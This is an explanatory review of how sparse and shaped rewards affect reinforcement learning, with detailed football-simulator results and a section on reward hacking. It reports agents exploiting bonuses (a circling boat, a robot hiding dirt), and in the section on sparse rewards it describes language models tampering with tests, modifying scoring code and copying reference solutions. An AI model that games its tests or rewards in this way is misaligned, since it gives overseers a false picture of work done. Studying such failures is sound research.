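In this task, an agent pursues a target in a space with D dimensions. At the start of an episode, it may receive some information about the target, such as its velocity. It then chooses M velocities, one per time step, and can't correct them along the way. Its endpoint is the sum of these movements. The reward falls off along a bell curve as the distance between the endpoint and the target grows, so an agent that ends far from the target receives almost nothing. A small penalty for effort discourages high speeds. The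 agent learns its average velocity for each step with a policy gradient method, and adds a fixed amount of random variation to explore.

Without information about the target, the agent only has to learn one fixed endpoint. What matters is its distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective size. This size combines the width of the bell curve with the agent's random variation, since an agent that varies its movements more can hit the target from further away. If E is the square of this distance, and the effort cost is negligible, it shrinks according to

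dE/dt = −c E e^(−E/2)

where c collects the constants. There are two regimes. When E is below about 1, the exponential factor hardly matters, and the agent closes in on the target quickly. When E is well above 1, the factor is tiny, and so is the speed of learning.

Vastola and Rajan solve the equation for the time the agent needs to get from a distance d to a small distance ε. That time is proportional to

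Ei(d²/2) − Ei(ε²/2)

Ei is the exponential integral, and Ei(x) is close to e^x/x for large x. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives the following learning times.

| Initial distance, in effective target sizes | Learning time relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 46 |
| 6 | about 400,000 |

Two agents that both miss at first, one by a little more than the other, can therefore need completely different amounts of training.

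Extra dimensions also slow learning because the agent can miss along each of them, and the squared distances add up in the exponent. If the agent starts two target sizes away along every axis, learning takes 59 times as long in three dimensions as in one. The greater total distance accounts for a factor of about nine, and the rest comes from the reward signal weakening with each added dimension.

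The formula doesn't include the number of time steps M, so dividing the same movement into more steps doesn't change the learning time. Simulations in one and two dimensions gave the same result. The late reward has a milder effect. The agent first learns to reach the target, often along a crooked path, and only later straightens it to save effort. If the penalty for effort is small, straightening the path can take much longer than the final approach to the target, but its speed doesn't depend on the number of steps either.

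### Learning the easier cases first

The wait is exponential when the agent's random variation stays the same. If a designer instead adjusts the variation to match the remaining distance, the learning time grows only with the cube of the initial distance. Increasing that distance from two target sizes to six then multiplies the learning time by about 19 instead of 400,000. The designer's adjustments are a deliberate curriculum, but Vastola and Rajan find that a curriculum can also arise by itself.

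When the agent receives information about the target that varies a lot between episodes, it has to learn both a fixed part of its movement and the weights that determine how it responds to the information. If only the fixed part is wrong, the agent misses by the same distance every time. If the weights are wrong too, its misses vary, and in some episodes the two errors cancel out and it hits the target. These hits earn reward, so learning moves the weights further from their correct values for a while. This makes hits more frequent and provides reward for learning the fixed part. Exponential growth is again replaced with roughly cubic growth, but only if the information varies so much that the weights adapt far faster than the fixed part.

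A mixture of easy and hard tasks can do something similar. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that must carry out a series of operations in the right order. When they train it on series of different lengths, it learns the short ones first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is fairly steady if each length is only a few times the one before. If the gaps are large, the network masters one length and then stays on a long plateau before it suddenly improves on the next. They found the same pattern in experiments with multiplication problems, where more digits make a problem harder.

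### Is a late reward really harmless?

Vastola and Rajan conclude that temporal sparsity is comparatively benign. This holds in their model, but several features of the model favour that result. The reward for hitting the target depends only on the sum of the movements, so many different sequences can earn it. An agent that goes too far left at one step can make up for it by going right at another, which means a longer sequence doesn't require more individual movements to be correct.

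They also multiply the learning rate by the number of steps. Without this adjustment, the learning time would grow in proportion to M, which is still far from exponential. More importantly, they assume so many episodes and such small updates that all randomness averages out. Real agents learn from a limited number of episodes, in which every action gets credit for the effects of all the others. The model leaves out the noise this creates, which is one of the main problems with a late reward.

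The chain of N choices gives a very different result because wrong choices can't cancel each other out. If the agent were rewarded immediately for each right choice, each would improve at the speed of a single choice, q²(1 − q)², no matter how long the chain was. With one reward at the end, the speed is q^(N+1)(1 − q)². For twenty choices and q = ½, learning is then about 524,000 times slower at the start, although the right choices are the same. So by Vastola and Rajan's own definition, temporal sparsity can cause an exponential slowdown.

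Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their transformer. With a reward only for the final answer, the initial gradient is exponentially small once the series of operations is long enough. When they show the network the right result after every operation, it can learn much longer series. Showing the right result also gives the network more information than a reward would, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay, but it again suggests that late feedback slows learning when every step has to be right.

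Vastola and Rajan don't claim that their model covers all environments, and they expect learning to be more complicated when actions affect later situations. Actions in football nearly always do. A player can recover from a slightly inaccurate run, as in the pursuit task, but losing the ball ends the attack, as in the chain.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* tests the delay in a cooperative grid game where agents must cross laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Agents earn no reward for crossing a beam. The paper's term for such required but unrewarded stages is "zero-incentive dynamics".

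Two algorithms designed to find useful intermediate goals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better in this game than VDN, a simpler method that learns a team's value as the sum of its members' values. This is probably because MASER and HAVEN use rewards to help find these goals, and there were no rewards near the beams. When the researchers rewarded the crossings, the two algorithms could complete the task.

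In a second experiment, VDN agents received a reward the first time each of them crossed each beam, and the researchers delayed it by zero to four steps. The task and the number of rewarded events stayed the same. Averaged over 30 runs per setting, the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward arrived. The experiment covers only one small game and one learning algorithm, and four steps are too few to show whether the effect of delay grows exponentially or more slowly.

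## Football with a reward for goals alone and with a shaped reward

Half Field Offense and Google Research Football are useful for measuring how much training a shaped reward saves, because researchers have trained agents in both simulators with and without one. The main comparisons date from 2015 to 2021, and their algorithms are now outdated. Newer methods can learn some short drills with a reward for goals alone, but full matches remain much harder.

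### Half Field Offense in 2015

The player in Half Field Offense starts with very basic skills. At each step it chooses whether to dash, turn, tackle or kick, and it must also choose a direction and, for dashes and kicks, a power. To score, it has to find the ball, run to it and move it into the goal. Hausknecht and Stone thought that random play would almost never achieve this, so they gave the agent the following reward at each step t:

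rₜ = dₜ₋₁(a, b) − dₜ(a, b) + Kₜ + 3 [dₜ₋₁(b, g) − dₜ(b, g)] + 5 Gₜ

Here d(a, b) is the distance between the agent and the ball, and d(b, g) is the distance between the ball and the centre of the goal. K is 1 the first time in an episode that the agent gets close enough to kick the ball, and G is 1 when it scores. Otherwise, both are zero. The agent therefore earns reward for approaching the ball, reaching it, moving it towards the goal and scoring.

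The factor of 3 makes kicking the ball towards the goal rewarding, even though the first term penalises it. If the player kicks the ball one unit straight ahead towards the goal, the ball is also one unit further from the player. The reward falls by 1 for the added distance and rises by 3 for the ball's progress, a net reward of 2. With equal weights the net reward would be zero, and an agent that hadn't yet learned to chase the ball would gain nothing by kicking it.

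Under this formula, the agent has little opportunity to collect the same reward repeatedly. Apart from discounting, it loses as much reward by running away from the ball as it gains by running back, although this alone doesn't show whether the best policy stays the same. It also receives K, the reward for touching the ball, only once per episode.

The agents learned these skills in roughly the order in which the reward formula lists them. They began to earn small rewards for approaching the ball around episode 1,500, learned to kick it towards the goal between episodes 2,000 and 8,000, and started scoring around episode 10,000. By then, half of the three-day training run had passed, even though the agents received feedback at every step.

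The shaped reward was not enough by itself. Hausknecht and Stone first trained six agents with it, two for each of three methods of keeping power and direction within their permitted ranges. Only the two agents using one of these methods learned to approach the ball and score. Some of the other four ended up repeating a single action at every step, with its power and direction stuck at the limits.

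Hausknecht and Stone trained five more agents with the successful method, bringing the total to seven, and compared them with the 2012 RoboCup champion, a hand-written program called Helios. Three of the seven scored more reliably than Helios, which occasionally missed because the simulator adds noise to actions. The learned agents took longer than Helios to score each goal, and the reward formula contains no penalty for being slow. Six of the seven did better than an older type of learning agent that had ready-made actions for moving, dribbling and shooting.

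### The same task with goals alone

In 2021, *Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* removed every term from the shaped reward except the 5 for a goal. The basic agent used DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm that Hausknecht and Stone had adapted for Half Field Offense. It can learn the task almost perfectly with the shaped reward, but with the goal reward alone it never scored in training runs of 50,000 episodes. Hausknecht and Stone's agents had started scoring after a fifth as many episodes.

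The paper lists five runs of the basic agent, all with a success rate of zero. If there was no goal in any of the 250,000 training episodes, the chance of scoring in an episode was probably below about one in 80,000, and it could have been far lower.

However, the agent can learn to score without the shaped reward if it explores better. With a bonus for situations whose outcome it couldn't yet predict, it scored in 91.9% of test episodes on average. When its memory also kept successful experience for longer, the average rose to 97.8%. These agents trained for 50,000 episodes too, which took almost six hours on one graphics processor.

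Ready-made actions can also make learning from goals alone practical. According to the 2021 paper, a defender in an earlier project learned from success and failure alone because its high-level actions made success frequent enough. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a reward of +1 per goal in Half Field Offense, with three attackers against two defenders. Its players choose from the simulator's mid-level actions instead of controlling every dash and turn.

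### The checkpoint reward in Google Research Football

Google Research Football calls its goal-only reward SCORING. Its shaped reward, CHECKPOINT, also rewards bringing the ball closer to the opponent's goal. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal, and the agent receives an extra 0.1 the first time its team has possession in each region. The bonuses for all ten regions add up to the reward for one goal.

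Kurach and colleagues let the agent earn this bonus only once per region in each episode, and a full match counts as one episode. Without this limit, an agent could earn the bonus repeatedly by carrying the ball in and out of the same region. If each round trip took 20 steps, it could make 150 of them in a match and earn 15 points without shooting. With the limit, it can earn at most 1 point from all regions together, and after that only goals can increase its reward.

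If the agent scores before it has visited every region, it also receives the bonuses for the remaining ones. Suppose a player ends a short drill early by scoring from long range after visiting only four regions. Without the remaining bonuses, its total reward would be 1.4, compared with 2 for a player that dribbled through all ten regions before scoring. With them, both receive 2, apart from discounting, so the agent has no reason to postpone a good shot just to visit more regions.

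These rules limit farming but don't remove every conflict between bonuses and goals. An agent that dribbles through all ten regions and then loses the ball still earns 1. If it could instead score 40% of the time by shooting from outside the regions, it would earn 0.8 on average, so dribbling would earn more reward despite producing no goals.

### Full matches in 2019

Kurach and colleagues trained PPO, IMPALA and Ape-X DQN on full matches against the simulator's easy, medium and hard opponents. Ape-X DQN is a value-based method that learns from a large store of past experience. The table gives the average goal difference per match over five runs, first with the goal-only reward and then with the checkpoint reward.

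| Algorithm and training steps | Easy: goals only | Easy: checkpoint | Medium: goals only | Medium: checkpoint | Hard: goals only | Hard: checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 million | 0.05 | 6.23 | −0.74 | 0.38 | −1.32 | −1.25 |
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 | 8.71 | −0.84 | 1.11 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.01 | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.86 | −1.38 | −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 | 12.83 | −0.36 | 5.54 | −0.47 | 3.15 |
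| DQN, 20 million | −1.17 | −1.15 | −1.63 | −2.04 | −2.12 | −2.22 |
| DQN, 500 million | 8.16 | 7.06 | 2.01 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

Twenty million steps are about 6,700 full matches, or 23 days of continuous play. The longest runs last 19 months of play, or about 167,000 matches.

PPO gained the most from the checkpoint reward against the easy opponent. It was still drawing on average after 50 million steps with the goal-only reward, but was winning by more than six goals after 20 million with the checkpoint reward. IMPALA did worse than that with goals alone after 500 million steps, although the two algorithms differ in more than their rewards. PPO's figures stop at 50 million steps, so the table doesn't show whether it would eventually have learned from goals alone.

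The checkpoint reward made little difference for DQN. After 500 million steps with it, DQN's average score was about one goal lower against the easy opponent and about one goal higher against the hard one. Kurach and colleagues don't explain why. DQN stores past experience and can learn from a rare goal many times, which may reduce its need for extra rewards. Prioritizing surprising experiences can't be the reason, since the best settings for the goal-only reward turned this feature off.

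After 20 million steps, IMPALA did worse with the checkpoint reward than with the goal-only reward against all three opponents, but after 500 million it did much better. One likely reason is that the researchers tuned each algorithm separately for each reward, against the easy opponent, and chose IMPALA's settings by its results after 500 million steps. The term that encourages random behaviour ended up about 170 times as strong in the checkpoint version as in the goal-only version, which could slow early learning and still help in the long run. The agent may also have conceded more goals while it was learning to attack, but the averages don't separate goals scored from goals conceded.

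Because the settings were tuned separately for each reward, the table doesn't show the effect of changing the reward alone. PPO's learning rate, for example, was almost three times as high with the checkpoint reward. To tune the settings, the researchers tried 100 combinations three times each for each reward. If every IMPALA run lasted 500 million steps, its tuning took 150 billion steps per reward, or about 475 years of football.

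How the game is described to the agent can matter as much as whether it receives the checkpoint reward. In a separate experiment, IMPALA trained with this reward for 500 million steps on different descriptions of the game. With a stack of simplified maps from successive moments, it beat the easy opponent by 12.89 goals on average. With the list of 115 numbers, it won by only 5.73, close to its result with maps and the goal-only reward.

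Kurach and colleagues conclude that beating the hard opponent requires both the checkpoint reward and 500 million steps. DQN averaged +0.27 with goals alone, but its five runs varied by more than that, so this isn't a clear win. IMPALA's improvement from −0.47 to +3.15 is much stronger evidence that the checkpoint reward helped.

### Short drills

The simulator also has 11 practice scenarios, in which the ball usually starts much closer to the opponent's goal than it typically is during a match. Ten of them end after at most 400 steps, and the other is a full-length match against opponents who hardly move.

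PPO and IMPALA mastered the three drills with an empty goal in 1 million steps, or at least 2,500 attempts. In most other drills, they needed 5 to 50 million steps, or at least 12,500 attempts, to make progress. Corner kicks were the hardest, probably because the agent faces a full team that can also score. The shaped reward helped PPO greatly in full matches, but in the drills the two rewards gave similar results. A likely reason is that the drills' starting positions already make accidental goals more common, so the agent needs the bonus less.

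Controlling more players slowed learning at first but led to more goals by the end of training. In a drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, an IMPALA agent controlling one attacker averaged 0.38 goals per attempt after 5 million steps and 0.68 after 50 million. An agent controlling all three attackers averaged 0.26 after 5 million steps and 0.86 after 50 million.

Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2020), in *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL*, trained agents in all 11 scenarios for 5 million steps each. The maximum reward per episode was 1, as it is when only goals count. PPO reached an average score of 0.4 in every scenario except corners, and 0.8 in seven of them.

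They then reorganised the computation so that the program could play and learn at the same time. PPO reached the same scores in the same scenarios much sooner. In the drill with three attackers, the time to reach an average score of 0.8 fell from 144 minutes to 26, though PPO still needed almost as many steps of practice.

### Goals alone in 2025 and 2026

Two 2026 papers, *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the goal-only reward to make their football drills harder. In both, the agents control several attackers close to the opponent's goal.

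*Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the algorithm matters in this setting. Its method, EMTC, stores situations from successful episodes and gives agents an extra reward for returning to similar ones. It reduces this reward when the stored values of successive situations are inconsistent. The table compares the final win rates of QPLEX, a value-based algorithm for teams, when used alone, with EMTC, and with EMU, an earlier memory method.

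| Drill | QPLEX | QPLEX with EMU | QPLEX with EMTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 10.9% | 50.2% | 91.3% |
| Easy counter-attack | 10.2% | 25.0% | 64.1% |
| Hard counter-attack | 10.0% | 37.9% | 62.6% |

The simulator rewards only goals here, but EMTC adds a shaped reward learned from experience. This reward is proportional to how often similar situations have led to success, so it is zero before the first success and can't make that success come sooner. It helps the agents make better use of the goals they have already scored.

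Other recent work still uses the checkpoint reward. *HiComm* (2026) uses it to train agents on the hard counter-attack but counts only goals in the win rate, so it is easy to tell whether the agents have learned to score. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single attacker against a goalkeeper and five defenders for 20 million steps and reported the combined reward. The maximum was 2 per episode, so an average of 1 could mean that the agent scored in half of its attempts and earned nothing in the others, or that it reached every region each time and never scored.

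*R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects the RoboCup simulator behind Half Field Offense to modern learning software and tests agents in both drills and full matches. Its shaped reward gives each ball position a value based on how promising it is for the attacking team. While one of its players can kick the ball, the team earns a bonus for reaching a higher value than before in the same episode, so moving the ball back and returning it to the same place earns nothing. The team receives the rest of the bonus when it scores, as in Google Research Football.

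In a drill with an empty goal, QMIX, another value-based algorithm for teams, scored in 95% of episodes after 3 million steps, with or without this bonus. Its players had ready-made actions for dribbling and shooting. They also had an "action mask", which removed unavailable actions and forced them to shoot whenever the built-in program judged a shot possible. Without the mask, the success rate fell to 67% with the bonus and 65% without it. The ready-made actions and the mask make success with the goal-only reward much less surprising than it would be with the basic actions of the 2015 agents.

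The bonus appeared to help more when there was an opponent. In a drill with one attacker and one defender, QMIX with the mask scored in 61% of episodes with the bonus and in 25% without it. The 61% is an average of three very different runs, which scored in 96%, 86% and 0% of episodes. Without the mask, QMIX failed completely under both rewards.

Even with the bonus and the mask, these agents rarely scored in full matches and lost heavily. Qin and colleagues trained four algorithms to control all 11 players for 30 million steps, or 10,000 matches. MAPPO and IPPO, two team versions of PPO, lost to the built-in program by an average of nearly 13 goals per match. Players choosing at random from the same actions lost by 19.5. Most of the improvement over random play came from conceding fewer goals, since MAPPO scored only two goals in 150 test matches and IPPO only three. QMIX didn't score at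 all and lost by more than the random players did.

The bonus had little influence in these matches. A team could earn at most 0.57 from it in 3,000 steps, but lost 1 for every goal it conceded. For each algorithm, the bonus made up less than 0.3% of the total size of all rewards. Under the rule that prevents farming, a team that matches its best advance later in the match earns nothing extra unless it scores.

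These results don't show that modern agents are worse than those of 2019. In Google Research Football, built-in programs control the agent's teammates, while Qin and colleagues' agents had to coordinate a whole team. Their agents also trained for far fewer steps than the 500 million of the longest 2019 runs. At the speed Qin and colleagues measured for MAPPO with 12 simulators on one processor, 500 million steps would take about 37 days.

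*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes TiZero as the first method claimed to master the full game of Google Research Football from scratch, after 45 days of training with large computing resources. TiZero used a shaped reward rather than a reward for goals alone. It also used a hand-designed curriculum, matches against versions of itself, additional information about the game and an action mask, so its success can't be used to determine how much the shaped reward contributed.

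## How shaped rewards teach the wrong behaviour

The football rewards designed by Hausknecht and Stone, and by Kurach and colleagues, limit how much an agent can earn from bonuses. Some bonuses count only once, and others turn into a loss when the player retreats. Without such limits, an agent can often earn more from the bonuses than from the task. This is known as reward hacking or specification gaming. The learning algorithm usually works as it should in these cases, finding a behaviour the designer hadn't thought of that earns a lot of reward.

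### Bonuses that an agent can collect again and again

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a robot footballer that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. Because possession matters in football, they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), describe the robot as "vibrating" against the ball without ever trying to score.

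Suppose each touch earns a bonus b and the robot touches the ball at every step for ever. Its return is

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

A player that earns a bonus b for touching the ball at every step collects a discounted total of b/(1 − γ), or 100b when γ = 0.99. If a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, touching the ball forever is worth more than scoring when b exceeds 0.01. This threshold doesn't depend on the distance to the goal, provided the player can keep touching the ball while dribbling it there, because the player earns the same bonuses on the way whether or not it then scores.

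The threshold is 1 − γ, so it falls as the discount factor rises. For the values of 0.993 and 0.999 that Kurach and colleagues used, it would be 0.007 and 0.001. A designer who raises γ to make distant goals count for more also makes repeated bonuses more valuable. If the robot can touch the ball only at every fifth step, the stream of touches is worth b/(1 − γ⁵), and the threshold at γ = 0.99 is about 0.05. In a full match, play continues after a goal and the robot can go back to touching the ball, so by scoring it loses only the bonuses for the touches it misses in the meantime.

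The threshold of 0.01 for γ = 0.99 assumes that the robot is certain to score. If only one shot in ten goes in and every shot ends the episode, the threshold drops to 0.001. An untrained agent scores far less often than that, so even a bonus that is tiny compared with the reward for a goal can keep it from practising its shots.

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, kept small bonuses from outweighing goals in a simulated team bred by genetic programming, a method that repeatedly selects and recombines the best programs in a population. They scored each team on a list of achievements, from getting near the ball and kicking it up to scoring goals and winning, and made each achievement count for more than all the earlier ones combined. Getting near the ball was worth at most about a thousandth of a point, while a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Once a team could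 score, the smaller bonuses had almost no effect on its evaluation. The team finished in the middle of the table at the 1998 RoboCup, although its first generation had started with simple hand-written routines for running to the ball and kicking it.

Newer work with real robots also makes goals worth far more than bonuses. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a goal has a weight of 1,000, compared with 0.05 for speed towards the ball and 0.1 for forward speed. If speed is in metres per second, a robot running forward at the ball at 1 m/s would need about 6,700 time steps to earn as much from these two terms as from one goal. But until the robot scores its first goal, it learns only from the other terms, however large the reward for goals is.

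Repeatable bonuses can also be part of the game itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for their progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its laps to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

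### Paid progress and free retreat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

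Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, each lap brings it 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres further away, which earns 40 points. Riding straight to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points, as much as 25 laps. Without discounting or a time limit, circling eventually earns more than any fixed reward for arriving.

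With discounting, the reward alone may not explain why the agent stayed near its starting point. Circling yields only about a third as much reward per metre as riding straight. If γ is 0.99, riding straight gives a higher return whenever the goal is more than 38 steps away, because rewards from later laps are heavily discounted. Randløv and Alstrøm give a second reason: circles of a certain size are physically very stable on a bicycle. That would have suited an agent still learning to balance.

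In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a short line of positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and every other move loses 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right that doesn't reach the goal. One step right and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, a little over 100 round trips are worth more than going directly to the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going back and forth for ever is worth only about 51 points, and the goal is still the better choice. With γ = 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 points, which is more than going to the goal.

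The loop no longer gains points if the designer also subtracts 3 for each move to the left, because a round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus. Hausknecht and Stone's football reward likewise subtracts points for retreating, and Ng and colleagues generalised the idea into a rule called potential-based shaping.

### Distances that lead into a dead end

Penalising an agent for moving away from the goal can create a different problem, because sometimes it has to do so to get there. Suppose a robot stands at a wall with the goal two metres away on the other side, and the only way round first takes it five metres from the goal. If its reward is minus its final distance from the goal, it gets −2 for staying at the wall and as little as −5 for going part of the way round. Small changes to its policy make the result worse, so it learns to stay. In football, a pass back to an unmarked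 teammate can be the best move even though it moves the ball away from the goal.

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty equal to the remaining distance otherwise. The agent received this only at the end of the episode, so it could not collect rewards repeatedly, and reaching the goal still earned the highest reward. But the agent stopped improving before it reached the goal.

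In Trott and colleagues' simplest example, the agent had five steps to move along a bent, circular track. It settled at a point that was close to the goal in a straight line but not along the track. When they added a bonus for avoiding that point, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. They then tested two mazes, one with a moving point and one with a simulated four-legged robot. PPO with the distance reward never reached the goal in either maze. Two methods that learned from the sparse reward with extra help with exploration rarely reached it.

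A method called Sibling Rivalry avoids these traps without requiring the designer to know where they are. The agent makes two attempts from the same starting position, and each earns extra reward for ending far from the other. In the example with the wall, two attempts that both end at the wall get −2 each. If one instead ends five metres from the goal but six metres from the other attempt, its reward rises to 0, the most it can get without reaching the goal. The algorithm usually ignores the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless it succeeded, so that the agent doesn't keep learning to return to the wall. With this method, PPO found the goal in all of the maze experiments. The method requires a simulator that can start two episodes from exactly the same position.

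### Bonuses for keeping the episode going

Randløv and Alstrøm attribute the bicycle's circling to the bonus for approaching the goal, but in a set of slides, Parr attributes it to a bonus for balancing. A balancing bonus could plausibly have the same effect, because an agent that earns something at every step it stays upright may do better to keep circling if turning towards the goal risks a fall.

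An agent that is rewarded simply for carrying on gives up future reward when it finishes. For example, a football drill might end after a goal or after 400 steps, with a reward of 1 for scoring and 0.01 for each step in possession. Without discounting, a player that scores after 40 steps earns 1.4, while one that keeps the ball until time runs out earns 4. A penalty for each step can have the opposite effect. If the drill also ends when the player loses the ball, a player that hardly ever scores can avoid most of the penalty by giving the ball away immediately.

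*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model had written a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, walking forward for ever is worth 2, which is more than a goal reward of 1 received immediately. Turns earn nothing, but even if a third of the steps were turns, circling would still be worth about 1.3.

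### Rewards written by language models

That reward was one of many in the study. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of each task and asked it to write the reward as a short program. They trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes, usually in ten runs, each with a newly written reward. In the "refined" version, Claude could revise its program up to three times, after test runs of 500 episodes. The table shows how often agents succeeded in the last 100 episodes of training on four of the tasks.

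| Task | Sparse reward only | Language model's first attempt | Refined | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped a lot in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the agent has to complete several stages in order. Training without shaping for 4,500 episodes, the same total used for refinement, raised success only to 4.7% and 12.9%. In LavaGap and FourRooms, which mainly require finding a way to the goal, all three kinds of shaped reward did worse on average than the sparse reward, though the hand-written reward was only very slightly worse in LavaGap.

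Success rates for first attempts in DoorKey averaged 58.3% but varied enormously between rewards. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with ten different rewards and the same random seed, the success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when they trained agents ten times with the same reward. Whether an agent learned the task therefore depended almost entirely on which reward the language model wrote.

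Wang and colleagues found two common faults. Some rewards for individual steps were so large that finishing the task hardly mattered, as with the agent that walked in circles. Others were based on mistakes about the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the bonuses seemed too small to guide the agent at all.

Better instructions prevented many of these faults. When the first prompt included a full description of the environment and a list of typical mistakes, Haiku's first attempts averaged 79.2% in DoorKey. Those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 91.1% in DoorKey and 84.2% in KeyCorridor. Refinement raised both of Opus 5's averages to 99.9%, but it lowered Haiku's average in KeyCorridor from 52.1% to 46.5%. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six changes from refinement was statistically significant after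 correction for multiple comparisons, so it is unclear how much refinement adds when the instructions are already good.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

A reward can also go wrong because it measures the wrong thing. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies this with a small example. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. It is supposed to pick up the dirt and carry it to a bin, one piece at a time, but it can also cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, excluding the bin, so the highest possible count is 24. The sensor gives the robot credit as soon as it picks up or covers the dirt, but the task is complete only when the dirt is in the bin.

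Osei first tested two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that always covered the dirt and one that always took it to the bin. Their average sensor scores were almost the same, at 24.0 and 23.9, although the first policy delivered nothing and the second delivered an average of 3.6 of the four pieces.

She then trained an agent for 500 episodes on a single layout, using the sensor's count as the reward. Its final policy scored 23, covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei had added a potential-based bonus for approaching the dirt or the bin, which made learning easier. Such a bonus can't correct a faulty task reward, because it doesn't change which policies are best under that reward, including those that exploit the fault.

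To fix the problem, Osei added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or still carrying it at the end of the episode. The new agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two pieces. She says its policy neither hides nor abandons dirt, but she also counts one penalty against it. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still carrying a third piece.

The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The results come from one final test of each agent on one layout. Osei proves that in this world the penalised events account exactly for the difference between the sensor's gain and the number of deliveries, but she could write such a penalty only because she already knew every way the agent could cheat.

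### Is a sparse reward safer?

An agent can exploit a sparse reward too. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that language models usually receive their reward only at the end of an answer. For a programming task, the reward may depend on whether the finished code passes a set of tests, so a model can earn it by tampering with the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models working on software tasks had modified scoring code and copied reference solutions.

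Still, a sparse reward usually gives an agent fewer ways to cheat. If only goals count, the agent can cheat only by making the simulator record a goal that it shouldn't. Each bonus adds another event that the agent might find an easy way to trigger, and the designer also has to balance the bonuses correctly. Researchers often fail to do this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to rewards from earlier research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

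The shaped return can't reveal such a flaw, because it rises as the agent gets better at exploiting the flaw. The boat scored higher than human players, and Osei's two trained robots had the same sensor score. A designer has to measure performance on the actual task separately. In football, goals are easy to count even when they are too rare for an untrained agent to learn from. For other tasks, people may have to watch the agent, and OpenAI suggests that even a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

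Automatic checks are less reliable. Wang and colleagues' system issued a warning when the average shaped return was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes. This check can catch an agent that walks in circles, but it can also flag one that is earning useful bonuses but hasn't finished learning. In KeyCorridor, removing the check raised the average success rate from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs for each version. The check failed in two tasks where simulated robots had to move forward as fast as they could. These tasks had no definition of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero and issued a warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

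## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In potential-based shaping, the rule that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state seems. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

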